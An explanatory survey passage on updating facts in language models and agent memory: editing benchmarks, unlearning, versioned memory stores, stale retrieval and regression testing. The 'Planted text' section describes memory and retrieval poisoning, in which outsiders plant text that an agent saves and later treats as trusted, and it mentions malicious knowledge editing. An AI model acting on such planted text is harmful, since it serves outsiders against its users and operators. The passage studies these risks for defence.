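Early tests reported success rates of about 96% for editing methods. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates when they edited Llama 2 7B to correct questions it had answered wrongly. With one edit at a time, ROME succeeded on 58.5% of the questions and MEMIT on 55.2%, and the average for six methods was 38.5%. The earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer token by token, so it could get credit for later tokens even if it would have got the first one wrong on its own. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any errors after that point. When the researchers made 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate fell to about 10%.

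An edit can also tie a name to an answer regardless of the rest of the sentence. In an example from *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an edit changes an actress's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model says that her mother tongue is English, but also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". With nine editing methods, Llama 3 8B made this kind of error on more than half of the sentences in three datasets, but on fewer than 10% in a fourth. Models can get negation wrong without any editing, so the edits may not have caused all of these errors.

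### Why the consequences stay the same

After a successful edit, a model may say that Lark 5 uses dollars but still write a sales report that divides every amount by a hundred. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 edits of facts about well-known subjects and found that the edited model got 19% of the logical consequences right with MEMIT and 21% with AlphaEdit, a newer method. On a test of whether other facts stayed intact, MEMIT scored 7% and AlphaEdit scored 100%.

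*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) has the best explanation so far. In an invented example, a model learns through fine-tuning that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan, then has to name her country's head of state without writing out any steps. The fine-tuned models could nearly always state a new fact like this by itself. But Qwen2.5-7B answered only 30% of 213 such two-step questions correctly, compared with 54% when the same questions relied on its original facts.

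To answer in one go, the model has to represent "the country she is a citizen of" internally, and the second step starts to use that representation in the middle layers. Fine-tuning mostly affects later layers, close to the output. In 62% of the questions Shi examined, the internal state was still closer to the old country than to the new one. Shi then replaced that state with the one the original model has when it reads the name of the new country. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%, which shows that the second step was working but had the wrong country as its input.

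Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training loss:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the edited model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's state when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. A similar term keeps the states for other people from changing. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to 71%. LEGIBLE also reduced side effects. The model kept 66% of its correct answers to the same kind of question about other subjects, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning.

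These models had 7 to 14 billion weights, and most of the tests changed one fact at a time. A model allowed to write out its steps would probably do better even with ordinary fine-tuning, because it could write "Japan" into its context and continue from there. An external store has the same advantage. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), researchers changed facts in a structured store, and the model used the changed facts in multi-step answers without retraining.

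### Deleting a fact from the weights

Removing information from a trained model is called unlearning. The most thorough method is to retrain the model from scratch without the documents in question, which takes far too much compute to repeat for every request. Methods that need less compute continue training the model until it no longer produces the information, but the model may still contain it.

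Shi's results show how this can happen, since the model's answers still reflected the old country after it had learned to name the new one. Liu, Xu and colleagues also cite Xie and colleagues, who found that carefully written prompts can make edited models return to their original knowledge. Both findings are about replaced facts, so they are only indirect evidence about deletion, but they give reason to doubt any deletion checked only by asking directly for the deleted fact.

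Asking more questions helps only up to a point. If 300 randomly chosen prompts fail to bring out a customer's bank details, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such prompts would. The operator learns little from this test about other kinds of prompt, such as one that supplies half of the account number or one written by somebody trying to recover it. Because of the reversal curse, a model that no longer gives the account number for a name might still give the name for the number.

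An edit can leave evidence in the model's weights. ROME's change to a matrix is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, which is an unusual pattern. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses that pattern to help identify which layer was edited and what kind of fact the edit was about. Someone with access to the weights might therefore learn what an operator had tried to hide.

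Deletion is much simpler if the information is stored only in a separate adapter, which the operator can delete. This requires deciding before training which information might need to be deleted later.

### Version histories

An external store can keep a version history, as programmers do for code. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide to the company's memory stores for agents, describes a system that records a new version each time a note changes. An operator can see what changed, when and in which session. To undo a bad change, the operator retrieves the earlier text and writes it back. Doing this for every note restores the whole store to an earlier state, as long as the needed versions still exist. The system keeps versions for 30 days and always keeps the most recent ones.

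This matters because agents can damage their own notes. In *Useful memories become faulty*, Zhang gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to puzzles and had it repeatedly rewrite them into general lessons. With those lessons, the model failed 54% of the puzzles it had solved without memory. An agent that could only keep or delete the original records did at least as well as every version that rewrote them. *MoM* (2026) also criticizes systems that overwrite old entries, because a wrong update can't be undone from memory.

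But a version history makes deletion harder. In Anthropic's system, old versions remain after someone deletes the note. Removing bank details from them takes a second step, called redaction, which erases the text of an old version but keeps the record of who changed it and when. The details may also appear in summaries, search indexes and logs outside the store. The operator can in principle delete every copy, since each is a file that somebody can find and check, but has to know where the copies are.

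### Outdated entries

Even when a store keeps a perfect history, an agent can retrieve the wrong entry from it. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested retrieval on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. For queries about the current fact, embedding search ranked an outdated entry first 53% of the time, and BM25 59%. In the cycling example, the old and new entries both name the cyclist, so similarity to the query doesn't favor the newer one.

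Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. But the old version usually stayed in the context, and one of the two language models Murshed tested answered worse than it had without the sorting. In another comparison, two systems ranked the same entry first for every question and differed only in the entries that followed. When the entries showed no dates, their accuracy in answering differed by 29.5 points with one model and 65.6 with the other.

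*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar effect after swapping a single entry. With the current fact and an unrelated one in its context, Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly. It answered only 33 (45%) correctly when an older version of the fact replaced the unrelated entry, even though the prompt explained which entry was newer. Qwen3's accuracy fell only to 87.8%. The test may exaggerate the problem, because in one example the "new" fact is that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the old entry names the real author, Beaumarchais. The model's weights and the outdated entry therefore both pointed to Beaumarchais.

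Overwriting the old entry avoids the conflict, but the software has to detect that two entries describe the same fact. In Murshed's tests, a system that matched full names put the current version first 97.2% of the time. That rate fell to 16.9% when later entries used short forms, such as a surname alone. A system that also accepted near matches reached 71.4%.

Outdated notes can be worse than none. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that has to choose the right tool for each kind of task and remembers which tools worked before. Partway through, they changed which tools worked without telling the agent. An agent whose memory only added entries then succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory and 95.0% for an agent with TEPA's repaired memory.

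TEPA files each entry under a key, here the kind of task, and counts how often later results support it (s) or contradict it (f). Its estimate that the entry still holds is

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws an entry when q falls below 0.3. An entry that has worked eight times starts with a q of 9/10, so it would take 21 failures to be withdrawn. To react faster, TEPA also withdraws an entry whose success rate over recent attempts falls below 34%, once the entry has at least three results. Withdrawn entries go into an archive, where a search can't return them but a person can inspect them, and TEPA can bring them back if the old conditions return. With withdrawal switched off, success fell back to 21.1%.

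Replacing old entries with new ones did no better than adding new ones and keeping the old, because the system saved a new entry only after a success, and it rarely succeeded while it was still following the old entry. Replacement did work in a different test, where new facts arrived as plain statements and a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, answered the questions. In that test, replacement scored 89.0%, the same as TEPA, and adding entries scored 58.3%.

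The 21% and 31% are weak evidence about real agents, because a fixed program made the choices instead of a language model. A capable model might stop trusting a note after it fails twice. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), agents worked with a database whose structure changed partway through. Agents with ordinary memory still earned an average reward of 0.500, compared with 0.215 for agents without memory, presumably because much of what they had learned was still true. Agents that also checked their notes against the database earned 0.565. In a test on users' changing preferences, TEPA did about as well overall as having no memory, and it scored only 4% on multi-hop questions.

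Checking stored memories helps most when a change in the environment makes an agent fail completely. *GLOVE* (2026) reports that one agent's success rate in a simulated online shop fell from 85% to 0% after the shop changed. Agents that tested their memories against the new shop recovered to about 90%.

Correcting an entry also leaves in place any conclusions the agent drew from it. If an agent has used the cents rule to write the note "divide Lark totals by a hundred", that note will remain after the rule is corrected. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies this situation, in which a summary still points to its true source but a newer record has replaced that source. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which notes depend on which, so that withdrawing a note also withdraws those that depend on it. In its tests, people supplied those links, and finding them automatically is still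 an open problem.

### Planted text

Some wrong entries are deliberate. An agent that reads web pages, emails or customer messages may come across text that an outsider wrote to influence it. Anthropic's guide warns that if the agent saves that text as a note, later sessions can read it as trusted memory. The note can then affect every later session that uses the store, long after the original message is gone, whereas a bad page in ordinary retrieval affects only the answers for which a search returns it.

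The most dependable defence is to limit what an agent can write. Anthropic recommends read-only access to anything the agent doesn't need to change, such as reference material, and its system enforces this outside the model, so text the agent reads can't override the restriction. Separate stores for each customer keep text planted in one customer's store from reaching the others. A record of sources shows which notes came from outsiders, and a version history lets the operator remove them.

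Detection is less reliable. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that search the web and write reports. Excluding pages that anyone can edit stopped the manipulation but made the reports worse. Simple automatic checks for unusual text in what the agents read or wrote did not reliably catch the manipulation.

Planted text could also reach the weights if a developer trains a model on logs of an agent's work. Deleting the log after training would not remove the text's influence. That influence may extend beyond the planted statement, given the earlier finding that training on insecure code made a model give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Direct edits to the weights seem to spread less. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that false facts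 were easy to insert but had much less effect on multi-step reasoning, a limit that also applies to edits made in good faith.

For training, most of the defence has to come before the update. A developer can leave out logs that contain text from unknown sources, have people review a sample of the rest, and record which logs went into each update. If a problem appears later, the developer can use that record to find which version of the model to go back to.

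### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers run most safety tests after training and before release. Some AI safety researchers argue that these tests are much less reassuring if a model keeps training while people use it, because the model in use may no longer be the one that passed. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, has updated a model from its users' sessions as often as every five hours. At that pace, a model would be updated several times during a day-long test.

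Notes change an agent's behaviour, as weight updates do, so testing an agent with an empty store doesn't show how it will behave after a year of work. But people can read notes, compare two versions line by line and rerun the test without them. This advantage over weight updates is smaller when an agent has written hundreds of files that nobody reads. A cartridge is also stored outside the weights, but it lacks this advantage because it consists of numbers that no reviewer can read.

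Several precautions would reduce the risk of updating weights. Dorovatas and colleagues propose training only occasionally, between periods of work, which leaves time for testing. Xu, Dai and Zhang propose holding back each update until it passes a set of checks, including one for lost abilities. Such regression tests compare a model's results before and after an update. Shi's results suggest that the tests should include facts closely related to whatever changed, because unrelated facts suffered much less. A developer can also release an update to a small share of users first.

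If adapters are kept separate and the original weights stay frozen, the operator can test the model with and without each adapter, give a customer's adapter only to that customer, and remove it if something goes wrong. The rounding method in *In-Cell Learning* is another way to return to an already tested model. Restoring old weights doesn't remove notes that the faulty version wrote to the external store, so the operator may also have to restore the store to the same date.
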